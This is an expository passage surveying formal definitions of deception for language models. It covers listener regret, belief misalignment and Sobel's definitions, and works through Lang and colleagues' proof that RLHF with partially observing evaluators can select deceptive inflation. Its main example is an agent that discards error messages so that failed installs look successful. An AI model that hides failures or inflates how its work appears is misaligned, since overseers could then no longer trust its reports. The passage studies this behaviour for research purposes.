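Testing for intention requires knowing what an agent would have done in other situations, but an auditor often has only one transcript. *ASSERT* (2026), a procedure for auditing chatbots, leaves intention out because nobody can identify it from a transcript. It counts a chatbot as deceptive if the chatbot misrepresents something material, meaning that a correction would plausibly change what the user understands, relies on or decides.

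Definitions of this kind are based on what happens to the listener, regardless of what is in the deceiver's mind. As Shkolnikov points out, a language model may repeat a common misconception because its training text favours it, or may choose a falsehood for its expected effect. A definition based on effects treats both cases alike.

### Why counting false statements is not enough

In *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024) give four reasons against using the simplest measure of effect, the number of false statements the listener hears. Their running example is a seller, Sam, who wants a buyer, Luca, to come to a house viewing.

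Sam cannot describe every feature of the house, so he must omit some. Sam can also mislead Luca with the truth. If Sam mentions that the house has many bathrooms, Luca may wrongly conclude that it has many bedrooms. A lie can also lead Luca to a true belief. If a small house has many bedrooms and Sam calls it big, Luca may rightly conclude that it has many bedrooms. Both bedroom examples come from a follow-up paper, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). A falsehood can also lead listeners to act more in line with their own goals, as when a nutritionist exaggerates the benefits of exercise and a reluctant patient takes it up.

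### The listener's regret

The 2024 paper describes the speaker's problem as a communication POMDP. The state includes the state of the world, the listener's belief about the world, and the policy the listener assumes the speaker is following. The speaker acts by sending messages and observes only what the listener does. The problem is partially observable because Sam may not know what Luca believes or how much Luca trusts sellers.

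After each message, the listener updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the policy it assumes the speaker follows, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. The assumed policy may be wrong. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a speaker can often plan for a naive listener, since people do not usually expect deception.

The degree of deception is the listener's regret, or how much the listener loses by listening:

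Regret = Σₜ E[r_L | acting on b₀] − Σₜ E[r_L | acting on bₜ]

Here r_L is the listener's reward, b₀ is the prior belief, and bₜ is the belief after the messages up to time t. Positive regret means that the speaker was deceptive, negative regret that the speaker was altruistic, and zero regret that the speaker was neutral. The formula in the paper has the two terms in the opposite order, which would make regret negative when the listener loses. The formula above reverses them because, according to the paper's text, positive regret means deception, and Kim and colleagues also describe the quantity as the regret that the listener incurs by listening.

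Suppose the house has a garage, stands on a noisy street and has no garden. Luca starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 each to a garage, a quiet street and a garden. Sam says the house has a garage and stands on a quiet street, and does not mention the garden. Luca assumes that any claim Sam makes is true with probability 0.9, and so now assigns 0.9 to both the garage and the quiet street.

Luca cares only about noise. A viewing is worth 4 if the street is quiet and −6 if it is noisy, and staying at home is worth 0. Before the conversation, a viewing was worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 on average, so Luca would have stayed at home. Afterwards it seems to be worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3, so Luca goes and gets −6. The regret is 0 − (−6) = 6.

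The reward r_L can also stand for the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. Luca's error about the garage has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, the error about the street has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, and the error about the garden is still 0.5. The total is 1.5 both before and after, so the belief regret is zero, and the two sentences that were deceptive under the other choice of reward are neutral under this one.

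Regret applies to one state of the world at a time. If sellers like Sam are right about the street nine times in ten, and half of all streets are quiet, Luca gains 1.5 per house on average by listening, even though he loses 6 on this one. Information cannot lower the average payoff of a listener who interprets it correctly, so a positive average regret means that the listener has misjudged the speaker. It does not mean that the speaker lied. The communication POMDP excludes honest mistakes by assuming that the speaker knows the true state. If Sam could be wrong about the street, the formula would give an honest mistake the same score as a lie.

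### Comparing regret with people's judgements

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 people to rate how deceptive a speaker was on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw ten scenarios for each of three situations: a house sale, a nutritionist advising a patient, and small talk between colleagues. A language model turned the speaker's messages into ordinary sentences. The table gives the correlation between people's ratings and each measure, with GPT-4's ratings for comparison.

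| Situation | Task regret | Belief regret | Both combined | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret came closer to people's ratings than task regret in every situation, so the raters seem to have cared more about whether the listener was misinformed than about how much that hurt the task outcome. The combined measure did best, but its weights came from a regression. If the researchers fitted the regression to the same ratings, the combined measure could hardly have done worse than either measure alone. Even a correlation of 0.70 accounts for only about half of the variation in the ratings, and 0.37 for about a seventh.

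### Belief misalignment

The 2025 paper concentrates on beliefs. It represents the world as a list φ of facts, each either true (1) or false (0), and defines belief misalignment as

M = (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / n

where b₀ and bₙ are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, n is the number of times the speaker spoke, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the errors over all the facts. For a single utterance, this is the belief regret of the 2024 paper.

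In the house sale, φ is (1, 0, 0) for the garage, the quiet street and the garden, and Luca starts with a total error of 1.5.

| What Sam says | Luca's beliefs afterwards | Total error | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a garage (true) | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| The street is quiet (false) | 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Both claims, one at a time | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
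| The truth about all three, one at a time | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

By this measure, the truth about the garage offsets the lie about the street, even though Luca does not care about garages. A speaker can therefore offset an important lie by adding true statements about things that do not matter.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested the measure on conversations between language models, in which one model tried to persuade another to view a house, follow nutrition advice, give to charity or accept a division of some items. A third model estimated what the listener believed after each utterance. Twenty people then rated 60 of the conversations for deception.

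| Measure | What it records | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Change in the listener's total error | 0.788 |
| "Deceptive regret" | Average size of each change in belief | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of utterances a model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of utterances a model judges false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A model's rating from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

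The "deceptive regret" in this table adds up how far the listener's beliefs moved, whether towards the truth or away from it. The 2025 paper cites the 2024 paper as the source, but the 2024 paper's regret is a different measure. In one of the 2025 paper's examples, an honest seller corrects a buyer who starts with two false beliefs out of five and ends with none. Belief misalignment is −0.667, which is very low, but "deceptive regret" is 2, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 2.5.

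Belief misalignment's lead over this cruder measure may be due to chance. With 60 conversations, a correlation of 0.788 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.87. The evidence that both measures improve on counting falsehoods is somewhat better, and they might do so because they can detect deception that involves no false statement. In another example, a shop's chatbot sells a laptop that has no touchscreen. When the customer asks about one, the chatbot praises the "responsive panel", which leaves the customer with a false belief even though the chatbot has said nothing false.

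The paper's example of omission works less well. A charity worker never mentions that the charity lacks a committed team and has not yet helped 100 children. The deception count is 0 and belief misalignment is 0.25, which the paper attributes to the omission. But according to the beliefs it lists, the donor held both false beliefs before the conversation began, so they add nothing to the score. The score is positive because the model that tracks beliefs recorded two new errors at the last step. According to the model, the donor had come to think that the charity had high costs and to doubt a kitchen project that the worker had been describing throughout. A measure that starts from the listener's prior belief cannot detect a false belief that the speaker merely leaves in place, which Chisholm and Feehan counted as a form of deception.

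### What the scores say about language models

Abdulhai and colleagues measured eight models, all from 2024 or earlier: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 27B, a Mistral model and four versions of Llama 3.1. The Llama models allow a comparison between a base model, trained only to continue text, and its instruction-tuned version, trained further to be helpful and safe. The scores show belief misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, in models that had not been told to deceive.

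| Model | House | Nutrition | Charity | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Tuning lowered the scores for nutrition and charity and raised them for the house sale, where misleading the buyer helps the seller. The paper says that tuned models often became more deceptive in bargaining too, but the score for these models fell in one case and stayed the same in the other.

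The paper reports that raw scores in the house sale generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 0.67 means that the buyer's total error did not change, not that the rate of deception was high, and any lower score means that the buyer ended up better informed. On that reading, buyers were about as mistaken after dealing with the tuned 70B model as before, and the other three models made buyers' beliefs more accurate. The reported increase of 235 per cent for the 70B model has little meaning because the scale's zero is the lowest score anyone obtained. The paper's headline figure, that models deceive in about 26 per cent of turns, matches the average deception count, which is based on a model's yes-or-no judgements and does not measure the listener's beliefs.

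The same caution applies to the training results. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the 8B base model over whole house-sale conversations, with a penalty for belief misalignment. The trained model scored 0.11, which is 77.6 per cent below the tuned model's 0.49. The raw values were about −0.84 and −0.27, so the tuned seller was already informing buyers, and the trained seller left them much better informed. The trained model's task reward was 0.40, compared with 0.53 for the tuned model. Supervised training on a filtered set of conversations reached a score of 0.25 and kept the reward at 0.52, which may be the better trade-off.

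Instructions had erratic effects. In the house sale, the tuned 70B model scored 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training overrides an instruction to lie, and that an instruction to be honest may backfire, as trying not to think of something does. Errors in estimating the listener's beliefs could also produce this pattern.

### Who stands in for the listener

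Later studies have tested newer models, though often with other measures. *LH-Deception* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and others on long series of connected tasks and recorded how often and how severely each model deceived. According to *HRGuard* (2026), the study found chains of deception that single-exchange tests miss. But *LH-Deception* did not track what a listener came to believe, and its models are also more than a year old.

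The more basic difficulty is that a language model usually plays the listener. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measured how the beliefs of models with up to 120 billion parameters change in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the wolves hidden among them. If a model trusted the player who made an accusation, it tended to accept the accusation without considering that the player might be mistaken or lying. Even if it distrusted the player, its belief moved towards the accusation. A listener this credulous would make speakers look more deceptive than they would be with people.

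*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) instead asked people to rate their belief numerically after every turn of a conversation. It warns that if a simulated listener does not update as a person would, studying it will reveal only quirks of the simulation. The 2025 paper notes a similar problem, that belief misalignment can overstate deception when a listener overreacts to minor cues. It says its own listeners avoided this because they were rational, but the example of the donor who came to doubt the kitchen project suggests they did not always avoid it.

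### An omniscient judge

Regret compares what happened with what would have happened if the listener had heard nothing from the speaker. *Formalizing Deception*, a 2022 forum post, instead considers what would happen without particular pieces of evidence. In its example, Alice, a police officer, must decide whether to convict Bob of murder. She earns 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, while Bob always prefers to go free. Judy wants what Alice wants, knows whether Bob is guilty, and knows exactly how each observation affects Alice. A set of observations is deceptive if Judy would rather Alice decided without it.

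The definition covers whatever pushes Alice towards the wrong decision, and nothing else. If Bob is innocent but was the last person seen with the victim, truthfully saying so can count as deceptive. If he instead invents an alibi because his true one sounds weak, and Alice believes it, the invented alibi does not count. The post acknowledges both results.

It also acknowledges odd results for sets of observations. Suppose that Alice convicts on any sign of guilt, and innocent Bob is nervous and has a weak alibi. If Judy removes only one of these signs, Alice still convicts, so neither is deceptive alone. Removing both frees him, so together they are deceptive. The reverse can happen if Bob gives two contradictory accounts. Removing either one removes the contradiction and frees him, so each is deceptive alone. Removing both may leave him with no alibi, so Alice still convicts and the pair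 is not deceptive.

A reader of the post objected with an example in which Alice wrongly believes that an invisible dragon lives in her garage. Bob falsely tells her that dragons cannot stand motor oil. She remembers that her car leaks oil there, and stops believing in the dragon. Bob's lie has made her beliefs more accurate, so the definition does not count it as deception, and Alice cannot use the definition to express a wish not to be told even helpful lies. The post's author had already conceded that one definition may be unable to track both the effect on Alice and Bob's honesty, and preferred to track the effect because Alice cares most about deciding correctly. Someone who wants to decide for herself what to believe might disagree.

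### What else the speaker could have said

Both kinds of regret and belief misalignment take the listener's prior belief as the baseline. In economics, Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, compares the message with the other messages that the speaker could have sent. Write μ(· | m) for the listener's belief after message m. The message is deceptive if some other available message n, which leaves the truth at least possible, satisfies

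μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a belief that gives the truth no probability at all. In other words, m produces the belief that n would have produced, diluted with error.

Suppose Sam truthfully mentions the garage and says nothing else. Luca's beliefs improve, so belief misalignment is −0.4. Luca still stays at home, so regret is zero. By Sobel's definition, Sam has deceived Luca if Sam could have described the whole house. If there is time for only one fact, mentioning the garage is not deceptive, though saying nothing would be. Under this definition, an omission can be deceptive, but only if the speaker could have avoided it.

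Sobel has two objections to using the listener's prior belief as the baseline. First, a message may count as deceptive even though it made no difference. If Luca concludes that the house is damp because a seller has called, and would conclude this whatever the seller said, the seller's words have not deceived Luca. Second, every possible message may leave the listener worse informed than before, so that the speaker cannot avoid deceiving. With Sobel's baseline, the speaker always has some message that is not deceptive, and no speaker can deceive a listener who ignores what the speaker says.

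But Sobel's baseline requires a list of the messages that the speaker could have sent. The rules of a game provide that list, but in ordinary conversation it has no clear end. Since a speaker could nearly always have added something useful, nearly every answer would count as deceptive to some degree.

### When deception does harm

Sobel's definition of deception does not require harm. A doctor who hides the details of a fatal diagnosis deceives the patient but may spare them pain. Sobel calls a message "damaging" if another message would have led the listener to a decision that was better in the true state. By contrast, the US Federal Trade Commission calls a practice deceptive only if it has a material effect on a reasonable consumer. Sobel finds this sensible for an agency whose purpose is to protect consumers.

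The relation between deception and damage depends on what the listener has to decide. Suppose the truth is A. Message n leaves the listener with probabilities of 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.30 for C, while message m leaves 0.45 for A, 0.55 for B and 0 for C. The listener gives the truth a higher probability after m. But a listener who has to pick the right answer, with the same reward whichever answer is right, will correctly pick A after n and wrongly pick B after m.

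In *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) pairs definitions of what makes a belief more deceptive with the kinds of decision in which such a belief does harm. The table gives four of these pairs.

| The listener's decision | One belief is more deceptive than another if |
|---|---|
| Could be anything | The other lies on a straight line between it and certainty of the truth |
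| Which option is right, where each state has one right option | It is the other belief diluted with error, as in the formula above |
| Whether to accept an offer | It gives less probability to the offer's being good when it is good, or more when it is bad |
| A forecast scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the truth | It gives the truth less probability |

The strictest definition, in the top row, guarantees that no listener does better with the more deceptive belief. With more than two possible states, though, it rarely applies to a pair of beliefs, because the two seldom lie on a line with the truth. The looser definitions apply to more pairs but guarantee harm in fewer kinds of decision.

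This helps determine whether a speaker deceives a listener whose beliefs become slightly less accurate overall but more accurate about what matters for the decision, a question the 2024 paper leaves open. If Luca only has to decide whether to view the house, the relevant belief is the probability that a viewing is worthwhile. Sam's two claims raised it from 0.5 to 0.9 when a viewing was not worthwhile, so they count as deceptive even though Luca's total error stayed at 1.5. By the same reasoning, a speaker who moved that probability closer to the truth would not have deceived Luca, whatever happened to Luca's beliefs about garages. To apply this, an auditor has to know which decision the listener faces, but a chatbot's users make many different decisions based on the same answer.

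### When the speaker benefits

The survey *AI Deception* takes its definition from the study of animal signals and asks whether the speaker gains, where regret asks whether the listener loses. A system sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

- the action brings the system an actual or potential benefit;
- the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, allowing for limited rationality;
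- the receiver's belief differs from the system's own belief.

The last condition does not mention the truth, so a true signal can count as deceptive. Suppose Sam wrongly thinks the street is noisy and tells Luca it is quiet, which it is. Luca comes to the viewing, as Sam hoped, and gains 4. All three conditions hold, so the signal is deceptive, even though Luca believes something true and the regret is −4. Carson would call this only an attempt to deceive. For sustained deception, which takes place over many steps, the survey instead compares the receiver's beliefs with the truth.

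The survey presents its definition as not requiring mental states, but the last condition depends on what the system believes. Some trained policies may have no beliefs, and an auditor cannot simply read a language model's beliefs from a transcript.

The survey also has to separate deception from hallucination, in which a language model produces false content by mistake. A model that invents a citation because it lacks the real one has made an error, even if this impresses a user. The survey calls such output deceptive if the model becomes more likely to produce it as the benefit grows, produces it repeatedly in similar situations, and thereby changes what receivers believe and do. To check the first condition, an investigator has to vary the benefit and see whether the behaviour changes, which is close to the counterfactual test for intention.

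## Training on feedback from people who see only part of the work

Developers rarely reward a language model for deceiving people, but they do reward it for output that people prefer, and people sometimes prefer output because they have missed its flaws. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what such training leads to when evaluators see only part of what an agent does. It defines deception by comparing how well the agent seems to perform with how well it really performs, without reference to the agent's intent.

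### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two records of an agent's behaviour and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the agent to score highly on the reward model. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have used RLHF or a variant of it to train ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Claude.

Call a record of behaviour s, and let G(s) be its true return, meaning the total reward an evaluator would give it after seeing everything. The usual assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that evaluators make mistakes but make fewer of them when the difference is large:

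P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β [G(s) − G(s′)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The number β sets how consistent the evaluator is. With β = 1, an evaluator picks the better record 73 per cent of the time when it is one point better and 95 per cent of the time when it is three points better.

The formula also works in reverse, so if evaluators prefer one record to another 73 per cent of the time, its return must be one point higher. With enough comparisons, a learner can work out every difference in return, which determines G up to an added constant. The constant does not change which policy is best, so comparisons from evaluators who see everything are enough to identify the best policy.

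This assumption is generous, as Filan points out in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a 2024 interview with one of the paper's co-authors. It lets the learner infer exactly how much people care about something from how often they make mistakes about it. Emmons agrees and says the point was to show that problems remain even with such helpful evaluators.

### Evaluators who see only a log

Lang and colleagues' main example is an agent that installs software on someone's computer. It first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on the card. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability p, which earns 10 points, and a failure loses 5 points.

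The evaluator sees only a log, which normally reports both successes and failures. But the agent can discard error messages by adding a short instruction to its command, and then the log shows only successes. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, so a hidden failure scores r points lower.

If the log says nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. Let h be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure. The evaluator then values the silent log at

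(1 − h) × 1 + h × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

The evaluator forms a belief about what happened from the observations and judges a record by its expected return under that belief. Lang and colleagues call this G_obs, the return as it appears to the evaluator. Ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen the full record, so it learns G_obs instead of the true return, G. The agent then maximises its average apparent return, J_obs, when it should maximise its average true return, J.

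The table gives both for p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5.

| What the agent does after the drivers | True return J | Apparent return J_obs | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs CUDA and discards errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Logging errors is best for the user, but output without error messages looks better to the evaluator, so RLHF selects the policy that discards errors. This happens even though nobody asked the agent to mislead anyone.

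The evaluator's belief depends on the log, not on which policy produced it. Lang and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment, J_obs would equal J. An evaluator who knew that this agent always tries to install CUDA and discards errors would take silence as proof of failure. With h = 1, that evaluator would value discarding errors at 3.0, its true value. In practice, people give feedback without knowing what policy training will produce.

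### Overestimates and underestimates

The last two columns of the table come from two measures of the evaluator's error on a single record:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The overestimation error E⁺ is how much better the behaviour looks than it is, and the underestimation error E⁻ is how much worse it looks. At most one of them is above zero for any record. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are their averages over everything a policy π might do.

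Lang and colleagues then compare π with a reference policy, for which they use the policy with the highest true return. They define two kinds of failure:

- Deceptive inflation: π has a higher average overestimate than the reference policy, and a higher apparent return.
- Overjustification: π has a lower average underestimate than the reference policy, and a lower true return.

The policy that discards errors meets the first definition because its average overestimate (1.5 versus 0) and its apparent return (4.5 versus 3.5) are both higher than the reference policy's. Lang and colleagues based the definition on one by Park and colleagues, who describe deception as inducing false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth. Here the false belief is the overestimate, and the purpose is a higher apparent return.

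Overjustification, which is less familiar, occurs when an agent corrects an evaluator who underestimates it, but the correction does more harm than good. In the paper's example, a PhD student spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but the research suffers because there is no time left to plan the next steps.

Emmons illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with housework. In deceptive inflation, a child who wants to go out and play might sweep the dirt under the sofa. In overjustification, the child might carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents can see it, although this takes longer and blocks the television.

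### Why one of the two must occur

Lang and colleagues' central theorem applies when the same events always produce the same observations. Suppose RLHF finds a policy π that has the highest apparent return but not the highest true return. Let π\* be a policy that has the highest true return but not the highest apparent return. Then, relative to π\*, π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

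The proof starts from a single record. If the evaluator overestimates it, E⁺ is the difference between apparent and true return, and E⁻ is 0. If the evaluator underestimates it, E⁻ is the size of the difference, and E⁺ is 0. In either case

G_obs(s) − G(s) = E⁺(s) − E⁻(s)

This holds for every record, so it also holds for the averages:

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Writing the same equation for π\* and subtracting it gives, after rearrangement,

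[J_obs(π) − J_obs(π\*)] + [J(π\*) − J(π)] = [Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁺(π\*)] + [Ē⁻(π\*) − Ē⁻(π)]

Both brackets on the left are positive because π looks better than π\* but is worse. The right side is therefore positive, so at least one of its brackets must be positive. If the first is positive, π has a larger overestimate than π\* and looks better, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π has a smaller underestimate than π\* and is worse, which is overjustification.

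In the software example, discarding errors looks 1 point better than logging them but is 0.5 points worse. The left side is 1.5, which equals the rise in the average overestimate.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result using a single evaluation error, J_obs − J. An inferior policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the truly best policy's by at least the difference in their true returns. This version is simpler, but it no longer distinguishes deceiving the evaluator from giving up too much true return to inform the evaluator.

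The proof uses little that is specific to RLHF. Emmons expects the same trade-off wherever a process maximises how good people believe the world to be. Filan adds that people who choose whichever system looks best to them would produce the same effect, even if no machine were trying to. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

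Evaluators cannot always avoid the problem by giving different feedback. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can aim for any of three outcomes, and the evaluator cannot tell two of them apart. One of those two is the best outcome, but an agent that aims for it occasionally ends up with the third, which looks different. Whatever feedback the evaluator gives, the reward model must assign the same reward to the two similar-looking outcomes. If that reward is higher than the third outcome's, the agent aims for the more reliable of the two instead of the best one. If it is lower, the agent aims for the third.

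### How suspicious the evaluator has to be

In the software example, discarding errors matters only when the CUDA installation fails. The agent then has a choice between an error message, which the evaluator values at 1 − 5 = −4, and silence, which the evaluator values at 1 − h(5 + r). Silence looks better if

1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or h < 5 / (5 + r)

When r = 1, hiding a failure looks better unless the evaluator is more than 83 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. This threshold falls to 50 per cent when r = 5 and to 20 per cent when r = 20. If the evaluator dislikes hidden failures no more than visible ones (r = 0), hiding looks better unless the evaluator is certain.

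Above this threshold, RLHF selects the policy that logs errors. That policy is best only if installing CUDA is worth attempting. An attempt is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is greater than 1/3. If p is lower, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but RLHF doesn't select that policy at any level of suspicion. An agent that stops always leaves a silent log. An agent that tries and discards errors leaves the same log when it fails and a visible success when it succeeds, so it always looks better than one that stops.

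Suppose p = 0.1, r = 1 and h = 0.9. Stopping is worth 1 point but appears to be worth −4.4 to the evaluator, who suspects a hidden failure. Trying appears to be worth −2.86 with errors discarded and −2.5 with errors logged. RLHF therefore selects the logged attempt, which usually fails but shows that the agent has hidden nothing. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5.

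Filan describes overjustification as a drawback of worrying about deception, and Emmons agrees. Filan also points out that the evaluator's belief about the agent's policy influences that policy. An evaluator who thinks deception is rare may produce an agent that deceives, and one who thinks it is common may produce an agent that puts its effort into proving its innocence. Emmons says that evaluators could in principle choose an interpretation of what they see that makes training go well, even if it is not the most natural one. The paper does not analyse how they would find such an interpretation.

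In Lang and colleagues' other example, silence has the opposite meaning. The agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log reports only failures, so the evaluator can't tell from a silent log whether the agent installed NumPy or never tried. A successful installation earns 5 points, and a failure loses 1. The agent can also ask for a detailed log, which proves that NumPy is installed, but reading it subtracts r points for the evaluator. The agent skips the installation if the evaluator assumes that silence means success, and produces the detailed log if the evaluator is suspicious.

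### The experiment

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator. They trained a reward model on the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct records, then computed the best policy for the learned reward. They compared ordinary RLHF with a version that was given the evaluator's belief and accounted for it. They set the penalty r to 1 throughout.

| Example | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about silence | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that knows the belief |
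|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | Hidden failure, 0.5 | Discards errors (deceptive inflation) | Discards errors (deceptive inflation) |
| CUDA | 0.1 | Hidden failure, 0.9 | Tries, with errors logged (overjustification) | Stops (best policy) |
| NumPy | 0.5 | Installed, 0.9 | Skips NumPy (both failures) | Installs with default log (best policy) |
| NumPy | 0.5 | Installed, 0.1 | Installs with long log (overjustification) | Installs with default log (best policy) |

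Each result was the same in all ten training runs. In a wider test, Lang and colleagues varied the evaluator's belief and the penalty. In the CUDA example, ordinary RLHF switched policies exactly where the formula predicts. The NumPy example had four exceptions. These results confirm that the derivation describes the algorithm correctly. The experiments involved no people, so they don't measure how often real evaluators hold such beliefs.

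### Why knowing the evaluator's belief may not be enough

The first row of the table shows that RLHF can fail even with a perfect model of the evaluator. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors. If an evaluator who sees this log thinks the two cases equally likely, the evaluator's choices reveal only their average value. Suppose each is really worth 10 points. The feedback would be the same if a success were worth 30 with errors discarded and −10 with errors logged. An agent that learned these incorrect values would discard errors.

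In another case Emmons gives from the same example, an agent that never tries and an agent that fails and hides the failure leave identical logs. Feedback on those logs therefore can't show which the evaluator would dislike more.

Lang and colleagues describe all the possibilities that feedback leaves open. Write the evaluator's beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each record. Each row gives the probabilities of the records that might lie behind that observation. The feedback depends only on B·G, the expected return for each observation. Another return function G̃ fits the same feedback if and only if

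G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must average to zero in every row, so that BG′ = 0, and it must be possible to produce G′ by assigning a reward to each state of the world. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the return up to a constant.

The second condition can remove ambiguity because different records share some of the same states. In the NumPy example, the evaluator cannot distinguish a silent success from an agent that never tried. But the learner can infer from other logs what Python is worth, and therefore the value of installing Python and stopping. Suppose that value is 0, the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that silence means success, and the evaluator values silence at 4.5. The learner can then work out that NumPy is worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points. In the CUDA example,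 there is no comparable log to separate the two kinds of success.

In the second row of the table, RLHF found the best policy even though some ambiguity remained, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. They also give an example where some return functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse policies than ordinary RLHF. More encouragingly, they show that without ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed belief produces only a small error in the inferred return.

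Using this method on a real system would require knowing what an evaluator would conclude from every possible observation. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't form beliefs about the complete state of a complex environment, and suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea and describes a special case. If the learner understands the observations no better than the evaluator does, developers can keep ordinary RLHF but train the reward model only on what the evaluator saw. The reward model can then no longer learn to reward failures that are missing from the log, because its training data doesn't include them. It would still have to give those failures low scores when it later evaluates a full record.

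### What the definition leaves out

Emmons told Filan that the researchers deliberately chose a definition that ignores the agent's mental processes. He calls it a trial-and-error notion of deception. Under this definition, an agent is deceptive if it learns, by whatever means, to give people worse beliefs because this brings it more reward. The agent doesn't need to know that the evaluator is mistaken, or even that there is an evaluator.

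The agent also needs no model of the evaluator, unlike the planners that include an observer's beliefs in their state, because the reward function already reflects what the evaluator fails to see. If a reward model has learned to score silent logs above error messages, the agent will learn to produce silent logs, just as it might learn to take shorter routes under a different reward.

Filan asked about a robot that opens a refrigerator, which for some reason convinces its owner that it has cleaned the whole house. The robot seems innocent, yet the owner's estimate has risen. Emmons replied that the definition fits ordinary language best when applied to a policy that training has selected. Training would not normally favour opening refrigerators, but if it did so because owners gave more approval afterwards, he would call the result deception. The formal definition only compares two policies,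 regardless of how they were selected, so this robot would also count as deceptive if its overestimate and apparent return were both higher than the reference policy's.

An agent that discards errors because omitting them earns approval produces the same logs and the same overestimates as one that discards them to keep the log short. The causal test for intention could tell the two agents apart, so the definition cannot replace that test.

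Whether an agent counts as deceptive also depends on the choice of reference policy. Emmons recalls a thought experiment in which someone doesn't know which name is on page 79 of a telephone directory. They would be better informed if a robot read the page aloud, but it would be odd to call the robot deceptive for not reading it. Comparing the agent with the policy that is best for the user avoids this problem, since that policy would read out the directory only if somebody wanted it to. Measuring errors in the return has a similar effect because it ignores mistakes about things the evaluator doesn't value, whereas belief misalignment counts errors about every fact on its list.

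Filan raised two difficulties with this baseline. If the best policy leaves people with a large overestimate, a trained agent can mislead them almost as badly without counting as deceptive. The best policy may also happen to correct errors in a way that no realistic agent could learn, and an agent that leaves those errors in place may then count as deceptive. The researchers considered letting users of the definition choose their own reference policy, but Emmons says this gave too much freedom, because a different choice could completely change what the definition means. He also doubted that the theorem would hold for an arbitrary choice, but the paper's proof covers any reference policy that is truly better than the trained one and looks worse.

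An agent can also show deceptive inflation about something it did not cause. In one of the paper's examples, some episodes start in a bad state by chance, and the agent can choose a route that hides this from the evaluator. RLHF selects that route even when another would earn more true reward, and the evaluator overestimates how well the episode went.

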